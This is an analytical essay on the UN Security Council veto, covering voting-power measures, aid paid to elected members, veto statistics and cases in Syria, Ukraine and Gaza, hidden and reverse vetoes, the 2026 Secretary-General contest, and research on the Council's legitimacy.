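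A Council with eleven vetoes could still appear fairer by Abe's measure of concentration. The measure adds up the squares of the members' Deegan-Packel shares, so it is higher when a few members hold most of the power. It is 0.081 for today's Council and 0.059 for one where decisions need the agreement of all eleven permanent members and three of the fourteen elected members. Power would be less concentrated because more states could stop the Council from acting. Abe acknowledges that the measure does not account for how easily a body can reach decisions.

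### What the indices leave out

Abstention makes a large difference, because a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution. Suppose that each member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and that a resolution passes if it gets nine yes votes and no permanent member votes no. Of the 14,348,907 possible combinations of votes, 146,796 (1.0%) pass the resolution. This share is lower than before partly because members now vote yes only a third of the time. A permanent member that switched from no to yes would change the result in 2.3% of the combinations of the other members' votes, and an elected member would do so in 1.1%.

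The permanent member's advantage thus drops from ten to one to about two to one. When permanent members abstain, elected members have to supply the missing votes, so they are decisive more often. A one-in-three chance of abstaining is probably too high for most resolutions, so a realistic ratio may lie between these two.

Treating votes as coin tosses also leaves out members' friendships and rivalries. Hosli and colleagues tested how much this matters using the five permanent members' votes in the General Assembly from 1946 to 2002. The United States tended to vote with Britain (a correlation of 0.61) and against Russia (−0.36). Including these patterns in the calculation lowered the Council's power to act only from 2.59% to 2.51%, because the friendships and rivalries nearly cancelled out.

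But that test still assumed that each member had an even chance of voting yes, which is less realistic than assuming independence. Negative votes are rare in the Council, as Hosli and colleagues point out, partly because governments seldom ask for a vote they expect to lose. If each permanent member independently approved 90% of drafts, all five would approve 59% of them, and eleven veto holders would all approve 31%. On these more generous assumptions, six extra vetoes would cut the Council's output by about half, which is still a large drop but far smaller than the fiftyfold drop implied by even chances.

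Much of the bargaining happens before any vote. In 2004 France proposed a resolution on children in armed conflict, based on a report by the Secretary-General that listed the places affected. Russia and Britain objected because the list included Chechnya and Northern Ireland. In closed talks, the members changed "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern" and then adopted resolution 1539 unanimously. The voting record doesn't show that Russia and Britain had used the threat of a veto to get the wording they wanted. Permanent members also know more about old disputes such as Cyprus, because they sat through years of private discussions before most elected members arrived.

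The indices also give all five permanent members the same power, although their ability to act outside the Council differs greatly. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to authorise the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but their draft never came to a vote, and they invaded anyway. France could use its veto to keep the Council from approving the war, but not to stop it. A veto is worth less against states that can act without the Council's approval.

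### Paying for elected members' votes

The political scientist Barry O'Neill calculated the Shapley-Shubik figures for the Council in 1996. They don't show that elected members are not worth bribing, though some have read them that way. The indices describe power before anyone knows what the members want, but a government seeking votes usually knows a good deal about that. Suppose it expects three permanent members to vote yes and two to abstain. It then needs six of the ten elected members, and if each of the ten votes by coin toss, each has about a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote.

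In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) looked for signs of such payments in American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. States that win election to the Council may differ from those that do not, so they compared each country's aid during its term with its aid in other years. They also controlled for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. On average, US aid rose by 59% while a country was on the Council, or by about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level.

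The timing of the aid is more persuasive than the average. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received no extra aid in the quietest years and about 170% more, or $45 million, in the busiest. Countries campaign for a seat years in advance, so they can hardly know whether their term will coincide with a crisis. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected to the Council, peaked in its second year there and then fell back. This would be odd if membership had merely drawn attention to the country's needs.

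The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The calculation uses logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, Kuziemko and Werker counted a year without aid as a year with one dollar. A country that went from nothing to a modest grant therefore shows an enormous percentage increase. When they left out the years without aid, the gain in the busiest years shrank to about 40%, and members in the quietest years received less than usual.

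Aid from UN agencies rose by 8% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but by 53% in the busiest years. Most of the evidence for the 53% increase comes from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, whose directors have all been American. Elected members can also be punished. The United States cut its aid to Yemen, then an elected member, after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

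Lending by international organisations shows a similar pattern. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that elected members were more likely to take part in programmes of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. The link held after accounting for economic and political circumstances, and there was some evidence that the IMF attached fewer conditions to elected members' loans. According to Hosli and colleagues, the same three researchers found that elected members were also more likely to receive World Bank projects, but their loans were no larger.

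This does not prove that the money changed any votes. Kuziemko and Werker could not tell how a country would have voted without the aid, and most resolutions that reach a vote pass unanimously. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) came closer by matching payments with Council votes from 1960 to 2015. It found that US allies received more American aid when they voted with the United States, while less friendly states that did so received IMF loans. Elected members that voted against the United States got neither reward. This fits vote buying well, but a donor might also reward governments that would have voted its way without payment.

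The money may not help the recipients much. Hosli and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, which found that elected members' economies shrank relative to other countries' during their terms and just afterwards. Press freedom also tended to decline, and both effects were strongest in non-democracies.

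## How has the veto changed what the Security Council does?

The five permanent members have used the veto very unequally, although the formulas for voting power treat them as equals. From 1946 to the end of 2025 they cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia, which took over its seat, cast almost half of them. Britain and France have cast none since December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a condemnation of its invasion of Panama. The breakdown by period comes from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), a running table by Sievers and Daws.

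| Vetoes cast by | 1946–1989 | 1990–2010 | 2011–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 6 | 35 | 155 |
| United States | 67 | 15 | 12 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Not officially attributed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 233 | 26 | 61 | 320 |

Vetoes blocked at least three more drafts in 2026, each with eleven votes in favour. In April Russia and China vetoed a Bahraini draft on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (TRT World, *UNSC fails to pass Hormuz navigation resolution after Russia-China veto*, 2026). In September they blocked another year of monitoring for the sanctions on Iran. On 30 October Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara (The Rio Times, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*, 2026). These brought the totals to at least 325 vetoes on 267 proposals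 by early December.

These totals depend on a counting rule. The British government note *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's negative vote generally counts as a veto only if the draft had enough votes to pass without it. Two permanent members voting against such a draft add two vetoes to the total. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, gives lower figures than SCProcedure because it omits some membership votes from December 1955 and several amendments. Both lists mostly leave out closed votes on the Secretary-General, including China's sixteen votes against Kurt Waldheim in 1981, which would raise China's total by three-quarters.

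In the early decades the Soviet Union was usually outnumbered. At least 40 of its 114 vetoes blocked applicants for UN membership, often the same ones repeatedly, including Italy on five dates between 1947 and 1952. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970, after decolonisation had changed the UN's membership, and has since used the veto more than any other state, most often to protect Israel. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had taken power. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten more on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Since 2007, China has vetoed drafts only jointly with Russia.

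### Was the Council paralysed?

Vetoes show only what failed. The Council numbers its resolutions in a single sequence, which makes it easy to compare them with what passed.

| Period | Resolutions adopted | Per year | Proposals vetoed | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 646 | 15 | 193 | 4.4 |
| 1990–1999 | 638 | 64 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 682 | 62 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 2011–2025 | 845 | 56 | 47 | 3.1 |

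During the Cold War, permanent members vetoed roughly one proposal for every three the Council adopted. In the 1990s they vetoed one for every 64, and since 2011 they have vetoed one for every 18. The recent veto rate is therefore much closer to that of the 1990s than to that of the Cold War.

Estimating what share of these resolutions used the coercive powers of Chapter VII requires judgement, because members sometimes leave a resolution's legal basis vague to reach agreement. Sanctions are easier to count. The Council created only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. In the 1990s it imposed sanctions on more than ten targets, including Iraq, Yugoslavia, Libya and the Taliban.

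Even the two Cold War cases show that the Council can still act on a subject after a draft is vetoed. On 31 October 1977 Britain, France and the United States vetoed three drafts on South Africa. Four days later, once the other members had learned what the three would accept, the three let a mandatory arms embargo pass.

The Council adopts fewer resolutions than it did in the 2010s. It adopted 61 in 2017 and 54 in 2018, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*, and 44 in 2025. The United Nations' *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2024* reports that the share adopted unanimously also fell, from 70% in 2023 to 65% in 2024. In 2025 the number of unanimous resolutions fell again, but vetoes were also at their lowest since 2021, as the United Nations noted in its review of that year. The number of vetoes is therefore a misleading measure of relations between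 members when used alone.

Part of the rise in vetoes since 2010 may come from a change in tactics. Sievers and Daws observe that some members have become less willing to keep their divisions private (*Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing drafts reveal an increasingly divided Security Council*, 2025). A government that once dropped a draft it expected to be vetoed may now put it to the vote so that a rival has to veto it publicly.

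The vetoes are also concentrated in a few conflicts. Of the 47 proposals vetoed from 2011 to 2025, 18 concerned Syria, 13 Israel and the Palestinians, and 6 Ukraine. "Paralysis" describes the Council's handling of those wars fairly well, but not its work as a whole.

### Syria

Russia vetoed all eighteen Syrian drafts, and China joined it on ten.

| Drafts | What they would have done | Votes in favour | Vetoed by |
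|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011; February and July 2012 | Condemn the repression, back an Arab League plan for a transition, threaten sanctions | 9, 13, 11 | Russia, China |
| May 2014 | Refer the war to the International Criminal Court | 13 | Russia, China |
| October 2016 | Stop the bombing of Aleppo | 11 | Russia |
| December 2016; September 2019 | Impose ceasefires in Aleppo and Idlib | 11, 12 | Russia, China |
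| February 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical weapons | 9 | Russia, China |
| Five drafts, April 2017 to April 2018 | Condemn a chemical attack; keep or replace the investigators | 10 to 12 | Russia |
| December 2019; two in July 2020 | Renew permission for cross-border aid | 13 each | Russia, China |
| July 2022; July 2023 | Renew permission for cross-border aid | 13 each | Russia |

None of the drafts would have authorised an invasion. Russia nevertheless pointed to Libya, where NATO had helped to overthrow the government after Russia abstained on a March 2011 resolution to protect civilians. By August 2015 the war in Syria had killed more than 250,000 people. Russia began bombing in support of the Syrian government the following month.

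It is hard to say what the early drafts would have achieved, since a government fighting for survival might have ignored a condemnation or put up with sanctions. Some later vetoes had much clearer effects. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court needed a referral from the Council for jurisdiction over the whole war, and it never got one. The team investigating chemical attacks lost its mandate in November 2017, after three vetoes in less than four weeks, when it had just blamed the Syrian government for an attack. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty, who can decide by a two-thirds majority with no veto, gave their own inspectors the power to assign blame.

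A permanent member can use an authorization's expiry date to narrow it, as Russia did with cross-border aid to Syria. In 2014 the Council temporarily allowed the UN to bring aid through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Russia vetoed the broader renewals and let narrower ones pass, so the four crossings became two in January 2020 and one that July. In July 2023 the Council could not agree on any renewal. The UN then needed the Syrian government's consent to use the remaining crossing, as Damascus and Moscow had wanted from the start.

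### Ukraine

Russia used its veto to protect an ally in Syria and to protect itself over Ukraine. On 15 March 2014 thirteen members supported a draft that rejected the referendum Russia was organising in occupied Crimea. Russia vetoed the draft, held the referendum the next day and annexed the peninsula within the week. In July 2015 it vetoed an international tribunal for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. A Dutch court tried the case instead and convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

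On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it vetoed a draft resolution deploring the aggression. Eleven members voted for the draft, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 30 September, Russia vetoed a draft condemning the referendums it had staged in four more Ukrainian regions. Ten members voted for that draft, and Vladimir Putin signed the treaties annexing the regions the same day.

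By February 2025 the United States had changed its position on the wording, and it drafted a resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine without naming an aggressor. European members proposed amendments to reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity and to call for a just peace in line with the Charter. Russia vetoed both amendments, while the United States abstained. The unamended text then passed with American and Russian support, and the five European members, including Britain and France, abstained.

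A resolution was unlikely to make Russian troops leave, but a binding order for sanctions would have applied to every UN member, including China and India, which went on buying Russian oil. Nobody put such an order to the vote because everyone knew Russia would veto it. The count of six vetoes therefore leaves out what was probably the veto's largest effect on this war.

### Gaza

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel invaded Gaza later that month. Over the next two years the United States vetoed eight proposals on Gaza and Palestinian statehood, and Russia and China vetoed two.

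| Date | What the proposal would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Call for humanitarian pauses | 12–1–2 | United States |
| 25 Oct 2023 | Condemn Hamas and call for pauses (US draft) | 10–3–2 | China, Russia |
| 8 Dec 2023 | Demand a humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | United States |
| 22 Dec 2023 | Amend a text on aid to call for a suspension of hostilities | 10–1–4 | United States |
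| 20 Feb 2024 | Demand an immediate ceasefire | 13–1–1 | United States |
| 22 Mar 2024 | Describe a ceasefire as imperative, without demanding one (US draft) | 11–3–1 | China, Russia |
| 18 Apr 2024 | Recommend Palestine for UN membership | 12–1–2 | United States |
| 20 Nov 2024; 4 Jun and 18 Sep 2025 | Demand a permanent ceasefire and the release of hostages | 14–1–0 each | United States |

American diplomats first objected that the vetoed drafts on Gaza did not mention Israel's right to defend itself, and later that a ceasefire should depend on Hamas releasing its hostages. The Council adopted several other resolutions on Gaza in the same period, and one of them gives a rough idea of what the vetoed drafts might have done. On 25 March 2024 the United States abstained and the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, but the fighting continued. The truces of November 2023, January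 2025 and October 2025 came from talks mediated by Qatar, Egypt and the United States.

The vetoes may still have made a difference. A demand that the United States had supported and was prepared to enforce would have carried more weight than one it let pass and then called non-binding. But even without a veto, the American government would still have armed Israel and would not have wanted to force it to stop.

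### The hidden veto

Diplomats call it a hidden or "pocket" veto when the threat of a veto is enough to keep a draft resolution from a vote or to weaken its text. A mild example was the 2004 resolution on children in armed conflict, which was edited to leave out Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Security Council Report lists graver cases, including Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan, where veto threats stopped meaningful action during atrocities.

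Veto threats are hard for researchers to detect because members usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. A draft abandoned earlier may leave no public record, so most of the evidence comes from people who were present. Security Council Report proposes that an independent institute interview Council members regularly and log each suspected case, recording whether a draft existed, what it contained, who threatened it, and whether the threat was made in a closed meeting, in a private conversation or only by implication. It expects accounts to conflict, since the accused state can deny making a threat.

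Council members tried for months in 2025 to agree on a resolution or formal statement about the civil war in Myanmar but failed, largely because China and Russia resisted, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They agreed on only one press statement. The veto list for 2025 has no entry for Myanmar, so it doesn't show this resistance.

Sometimes the Council fails to act because most members don't want to, rather than because of a hidden veto. In Rwanda in 1994, few governments were willing to send troops, so a Council without vetoes might also have failed. To show that a hidden veto occurred, a researcher needs evidence that at least nine members wanted the stronger text and gave it up because of a permanent member's position. Nobody has yet counted the cases that meet this standard across the Council's whole history.

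The official veto count is also misleading because it leaves out drafts that fail to get nine votes. SCProcedure's *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (2025) lists 31 such drafts as of January 2025. In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Russia proposed a ceasefire and got only four votes in favour. Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East* (2026) reports that the United States voted against the draft, but this did not count as a veto because the draft had fewer than nine votes. A permanent member with enough support on the Council can therefore defeat drafts without adding to its veto total, and the United States usually has more support there than Russia.

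Members can also obstruct the Council's work in its committees, which operate by consensus and so can be blocked without a vote. Russia and China's veto in September 2026 ended a panel of experts on Iran that had never started work. The two countries had already rejected eight candidates for the panel in April, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), and the committee above it had no chair because members could not agree on how to share out such posts.

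### The reverse veto

A Council measure with no end date stays in force until the Council passes another resolution to end it, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. One permanent member can therefore keep a measure going alone, even though it needed the agreement of all the others to start it. Lawyers call this the reverse veto.

The sanctions on Iraq are the classic case of the veto keeping a measure in force. The Council imposed an almost total trade embargo in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no expiry date. After the war it tied the end of the ban on Iraqi exports to disarmament, which the Council had to judge complete. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo, and aid workers were reporting severe hardship. The United States and Britain, which could each veto a resolution to lift it, disagreed. American officials also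 suggested that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein did, a condition the Council had never adopted. The Council softened the embargo by letting Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but most of it remained until May 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded. No member vetoed a resolution on Iraq in those thirteen years, because nobody forced a vote on lifting the sanctions.

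In 2000 the Council began to put end dates on some sanctions. An end date prevents a permanent member from keeping sanctions in place indefinitely by vetoing their removal (a reverse veto), but it allows a permanent member to end them by vetoing their renewal. Russia vetoed the renewal of the sanctions on Mali in August 2023, and they lapsed. The North Korean case shows both effects. The sanctions have no end date, and a 2019 draft by Russia and China to relax them never reached a vote. But the experts who monitored the sanctions needed a new mandate each year. Russia vetoed the renewal of that mandate in March 2024, which ended fourteen years of UN monitoring while the sanctions stayed in force.

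The diplomats who wrote the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to use the reverse veto deliberately. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) reports that two drafts to prevent or delay the return of the sanctions got four votes each in September, so no veto was needed to defeat them. Russia and China then denied that the snapback was valid and declared the sanctions permanently over from 18 October 2025. The default did not settle the dispute, and a year later the members still disagreed about whether the sanctions existed. That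 disagreement led to a veto, which the General Assembly took up on 1 October 2026, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported.

Resolution 2803 raises the same issue for a whole institution. The Council adopted it on 17 November 2025 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It endorsed an American plan for Gaza and authorised a new body, the Board of Peace, to carry it out. The Board's charter, signed in January 2026, names Donald Trump personally as chairman with no fixed term and requires his approval for the Board's decisions. States that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year are exempt from the three-year limit on membership.

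Under this arrangement, the United States could veto any attempt by the other fourteen Council members to take back early the authority they gave the Board. The journalist Ayesha Naz therefore underrates the American veto when she argues, in JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See*, that it became irrelevant because the Council had handed its authority to a body it cannot oversee. This reverse veto lasts only until the UN mandate ends on 31 December 2027. The advantage then passes to Russia and China, either of which could block a renewal. Naz recommends a sunset clause for future bodies of this kind, and the mandate in Resolution 2803 already works like one. The Board can continue after the mandate ends if its chairman renews the Board, but it would no longer have the Council's authority.

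An end date can also produce a result that neither side wanted. In October 2026, an American draft resolution on Western Sahara would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the UN peacekeeping mission there on 30 April 2027. Russia vetoed it and proposed a plain one-year extension, which failed with three votes in favor, one against and eleven abstentions. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reported that the mission's mandate was due to run out the next day, six months before the closing date in the American draft.

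### The choice of a Secretary-General in 2026

The contest to succeed António Guterres shows the hidden veto unusually clearly. Permanent members vote on candidates in informal polls that will not appear on any list of vetoes. Their ballots are red, so the results show how many of the five oppose a candidate, but not which ones. Officially the Council announces only that a poll has taken place, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) noted, but the figures leak.

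Rebeca Grynspan led most of the polls for the next Secretary-General. The National's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026) reported that she had ten votes in favour on 29 September and nine on 7 October. Either total would have been enough without the veto. In the sixth poll, on 15 October, two permanent members opposed her and two opposed Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana. Six days later the United Arab Emirates nominated Lana Nusseibeh. WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* reported that Nusseibeh gained only one vote between the polls of 20 and 30 November, but the number of permanent members opposing her fell by two. Diplomats then regarded her as one of the two main contenders, although Grynspan still had more votes.

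When the Council selects a Secretary-General, the veto rewards a candidate more for having few opponents among the five permanent members than for having many supporters among all fifteen. It also gives governments a reason to hold candidates back until the early favourites have failed. The Council's ten unsuccessful polls to choose a successor to António Guterres equalled the record of 1996, when the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali against the votes of the other fourteen members. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* quotes the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, as saying that without agreement the Council would have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options". In early December 2026 the Council had still not chosen a successor.

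### Has the veto prevented a war between great powers?

Defenders of the veto can accept most of this record and still think the veto is worth keeping. If a majority of the Council could order action against the United States, Russia or China, the UN's members would have to choose between fighting a great power and exposing the Council as powerless. The target would probably leave and take its money and allies with it, and the UN would become an alliance of some great powers against others. Security Council Report, which is critical of how states use the veto, calls it a "safety valve" that lets the permanent members restrain one another before a dispute turns into a conflict. On this view, a blocked Council is a sign that the veto is working. The wars in Syria, Ukraine and Gaza are terrible, but a war between nuclear powers could kill more people within hours.

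The League of Nations supports part of this argument. In February 1933 its Assembly adopted a report against Japan's seizure of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1. Japan's vote did not count because the procedure excluded the parties to the dispute. The next month Japan announced that it was leaving the League, whereas no permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN.

The Soviet boycott of 1950 is the closest thing to an experiment in how the Council acts without a Soviet veto. During the boycott, the Council recommended that members help South Korea and backed a military command led by the United States. By the end of the year, that command was fighting Chinese troops, whose government had no seat on the Council. President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces into action before the Council recommended military help, so a Soviet veto would have denied the war UN backing without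 preventing it. This weakens any defense of the veto that blames the fighting with China on a great power's absence from the Council.

Since then the permanent members have avoided open war with one another, but either the veto or their nuclear weapons could explain the peace. The list of vetoes can't settle the matter, because no vetoed draft would have ordered an attack on a permanent member. Defenders of the veto can answer that it deters anyone from proposing such a draft, which would make the hidden veto a point in their favour.

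To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare states that had only one of the two protections.

| | Nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The five permanent members today | Soviet Union to 1949, Britain to 1952, France to 1960 |
| No veto | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea; the People's Republic of China, 1964–1971 | Most states |

The Council has never authorised force against any of the nuclear-armed states that lack a veto. If the veto were the main thing protecting permanent members from force, the Council should have been readier to use it against these states. It has, however, put heavy sanctions on North Korea but none on Russia, which has a veto. This suggests that nuclear weapons deter war and that the veto mainly adds protection from sanctions and censure. The comparison is weak, because there are few cases and North Korea could long count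 on China to limit what the Council did.

Government archives would be better evidence. If officials in a crisis such as Hungary in 1956 wanted to use force but decided against it because of the Soviet veto, the records should show it. If they discussed only the Soviet army and its bombs, the veto probably mattered little.

Ukraine already offers one such clue. The right of self-defence in Article 51 extends to helping another country under attack, so Russia's veto could not have made it unlawful for NATO members to send troops in 2022. They chose not to because they feared escalation. President Joe Biden said publicly that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

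The claim that the veto keeps great powers inside the UN has better support, but Japan left the League of Nations over a judgement of its own conduct, while many vetoes protect other states. It is uncertain whether the United States would leave the UN over a binding order against Israel. In 2017 it announced its withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, partly because of what it called bias against Israel, but it had far less to lose by leaving UNESCO than it would by giving up a permanent seat.

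## Has the veto cost the Security Council its legitimacy?

The veto may help keep the great powers inside the UN, but the Council also depends on the other 188 members. It has no troops, police or customs officers of its own, so its orders achieve little unless governments carry them out. Critics say the veto makes governments less willing to do that, because it looks unfair and leaves the Council idle while people are dying.

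### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

Philosophers and lawyers often use "legitimate" as a moral term. In this sense, an institution's legitimacy depends on whether it meets some standard, such as giving everyone it governs an equal say, and not on what people think of it. The veto fails the equal-say standard, so anyone defending the Council's legitimacy has to argue for a different one, for example that the Council is legitimate if it prevents more wars than any alternative that states would accept.

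Social scientists usually define legitimacy as a belief. At a panel discussion, the political scientist Ian Hurd defined it as people's belief "in the right of an institution to issue commands", according to Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series, Part IV* (2011). Whether the Council has lost its legitimacy because of the veto therefore depends on how people's beliefs have changed, since the veto itself has hardly changed since 1945. The sponsors defended the Council in 1945 as a body of the powers that could enforce peace, while many governments now judge it by how well it represents the UN's members.

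Governments can stop seeing the Council as legitimate because of its procedure or its results. A diplomat who objects to the procedure thinks it wrong that one state can block the other fourteen, even if the outcome is good, while one who objects to the results might accept the veto if the Council stopped more wars. Abolishing the veto would resolve the objection to procedure but might not improve the results enough, because some failures have other causes, such as the shortage of governments willing to send troops to Rwanda. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) suggests that the deeper problem may be the gap between what people expect of the Council and what its members are prepared to deliver, rather than its structure or procedure.

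### Two accounts of the Council's authority

The UN Charter gives the Security Council vast formal powers but not the means to use them. Hurd's *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* (2002) argues that the Council's power therefore depends on the esteem in which states hold it. States also value being associated with the Council, so they compete over its agenda, seats and peacekeeping missions. Hurd's *After Anarchy* (2007) extends this argument to question scholars' long-standing description of world politics as anarchy. If states accept the Council's right to decide, at least one institution has some authority over them.

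Erik Voeten, another political scientist, gives a less flattering explanation in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* (2005). Since the Gulf War of 1991, he observes, states have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would harm them. This is puzzling if the Council's authority comes from law or morality, since it applies legal and moral principles inconsistently and does much of its work in private. Voeten sees the Council as an "elite pact" through which governments settle which uses of force they will tolerate. Its approval reassures other states that an intervention will not set the great powers against one another, and its refusal helps them coordinate against a state that intervenes anyway.

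The two accounts lead to different predictions if vetoes multiply. If Hurd is right, vetoes that states regard as abuses should reduce their respect for the whole Council, including the resolutions it does pass. Governments would obey less, ask for approval less often and care less about winning a seat. On Voeten's account, the veto is part of what makes approval worth having, because outsiders learn little from a yes unless a powerful state could have said no. More vetoes would make approval rarer but not worthless. The greater danger would be powerful states no longer treating the Council's verdict as a limit worth defending.

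The effect of new seats also depends on why the Council has standing. If states defer to bodies they consider fair, elected seats for underrepresented regions should raise it. If the Council's approval matters as a signal that powerful states agree, those seats would add little, but a permanent seat for India would strengthen the signal even if smaller states resented it.

### Speeches in the General Assembly

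Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, tried to measure what governments believe from their speeches in the General Assembly's yearly debates on the Council's report. They took every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all, and sorted the remarks praising or criticising the Council by subject. They counted at most one positive and one negative remark per speaker on each subject in each debate, so long speeches did not count for more. Of the 1,531 remarks they found, 73% were negative. The most common subjects were these.

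| Subject of the remark | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the great powers, especially through the veto | 115 | 6 | 95% |
| Other states' participation in decisions | 212 | 14 | 94% |
| Accountability | 175 | 73 | 71% |
| Fulfilment of the Council's mandate | 209 | 129 | 62% |
| Transparency | 229 | 159 | 59% |
| All subjects, including those not listed | 1,123 | 408 | 73% |

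Roughly two speeches in five criticised the great powers' dominance. On average, 43 states spoke in each debate, making about 300 speeches in all. Great-power dominance accounts for only 10% of the criticism, half the share for transparency, but that figure makes the veto seem a more minor complaint than it was. Almost nobody defended the great powers' position, whereas speakers disagreed about transparency.

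The timing complicates the case against the veto. Governments disliked it even between 1990 and 2010, when permanent members cast only 25 vetoes in public votes. The share of positive remarks rose from 22% in 1991 to 36% in 2003 and fell to 19% in 2006, although vetoes were rare throughout. The last debate in the sample took place before the vetoes over Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, so the sample can't show whether those vetoes made opinion worse.

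Governments also make speeches partly for effect. Binder and Heupel found that non-democracies criticised the Council's procedures even more than democracies did, and suspect that they wanted influence rather than democratic decision-making. Council members, including those serving only two years, were less critical than other states. Binder and Heupel attribute this to loyalty developed while serving, though members may simply find it awkward to attack a report on their own work. They conclude that the Council has a legitimacy deficit but not a full crisis, partly because governments are more likely to use such a debate to complain than to praise.

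### Americans and the use of force

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, tested more directly how the Council's support affects public opinion in the United States. They studied changes in the American president's approval rating during militarised disputes between states from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that the Council's support for a use of force raised the president's rating by as many as nine points. Support from regional security organisations and other kinds of UN action had no significant effect. But this comparison does not separate a veto from other ways of failing to win the Council's support, and presidents may have won its backing for wars that Americans would have supported anyway.

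An experiment can deal with both problems. Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, surveyed 3,824 American adults online about two invented crises, an invasion and a genocide. He randomly varied what they read about the Council's position, then asked whether they favoured American military action. For the invasion, he also asked whether they would blame their own government if the war turned out longer and costlier than experts had expected.

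| What respondents read | Favour force against the invasion | Favour force against the genocide | Blame the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council authorised force unanimously | 75% | 85% | 20% |
| It authorised force, but three small neighbouring states voted against | 65% | 79% | 26% |
| Russia vetoed authorisation | 62% | 76% | 34% |
| Most countries opposed force, and the Council did not authorise it | 54% | 74% | 44% |

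The second and third cases differ greatly in law, because the Council authorised force in only one of them, but respondents' support for fighting the invader was similar in both. Support fell by ten points when three small states dissented and by about 13 when Russia used its veto, and the difference could easily be chance. The veto had a clearer effect on blame, which rose by eight points. A president who goes to war despite a veto may therefore face more blame later if the war goes badly.

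These results don't clearly support either theory. As Voeten would expect, people seem to have responded more to the pattern of agreement than to the formal result. But the objections of three small states accounted for most of the loss of support, which is hard to explain if approval mattered mainly as a signal from the powerful. Respondents may have assumed that the neighbours knew the region best. Mikulaschek also analysed which beliefs linked unanimity to higher support. Respondents expected a unanimously approved war to bring more help from other countries, to be better value for the United States and to have a firmer legal basis. Beliefs about its morality made no detectable difference.

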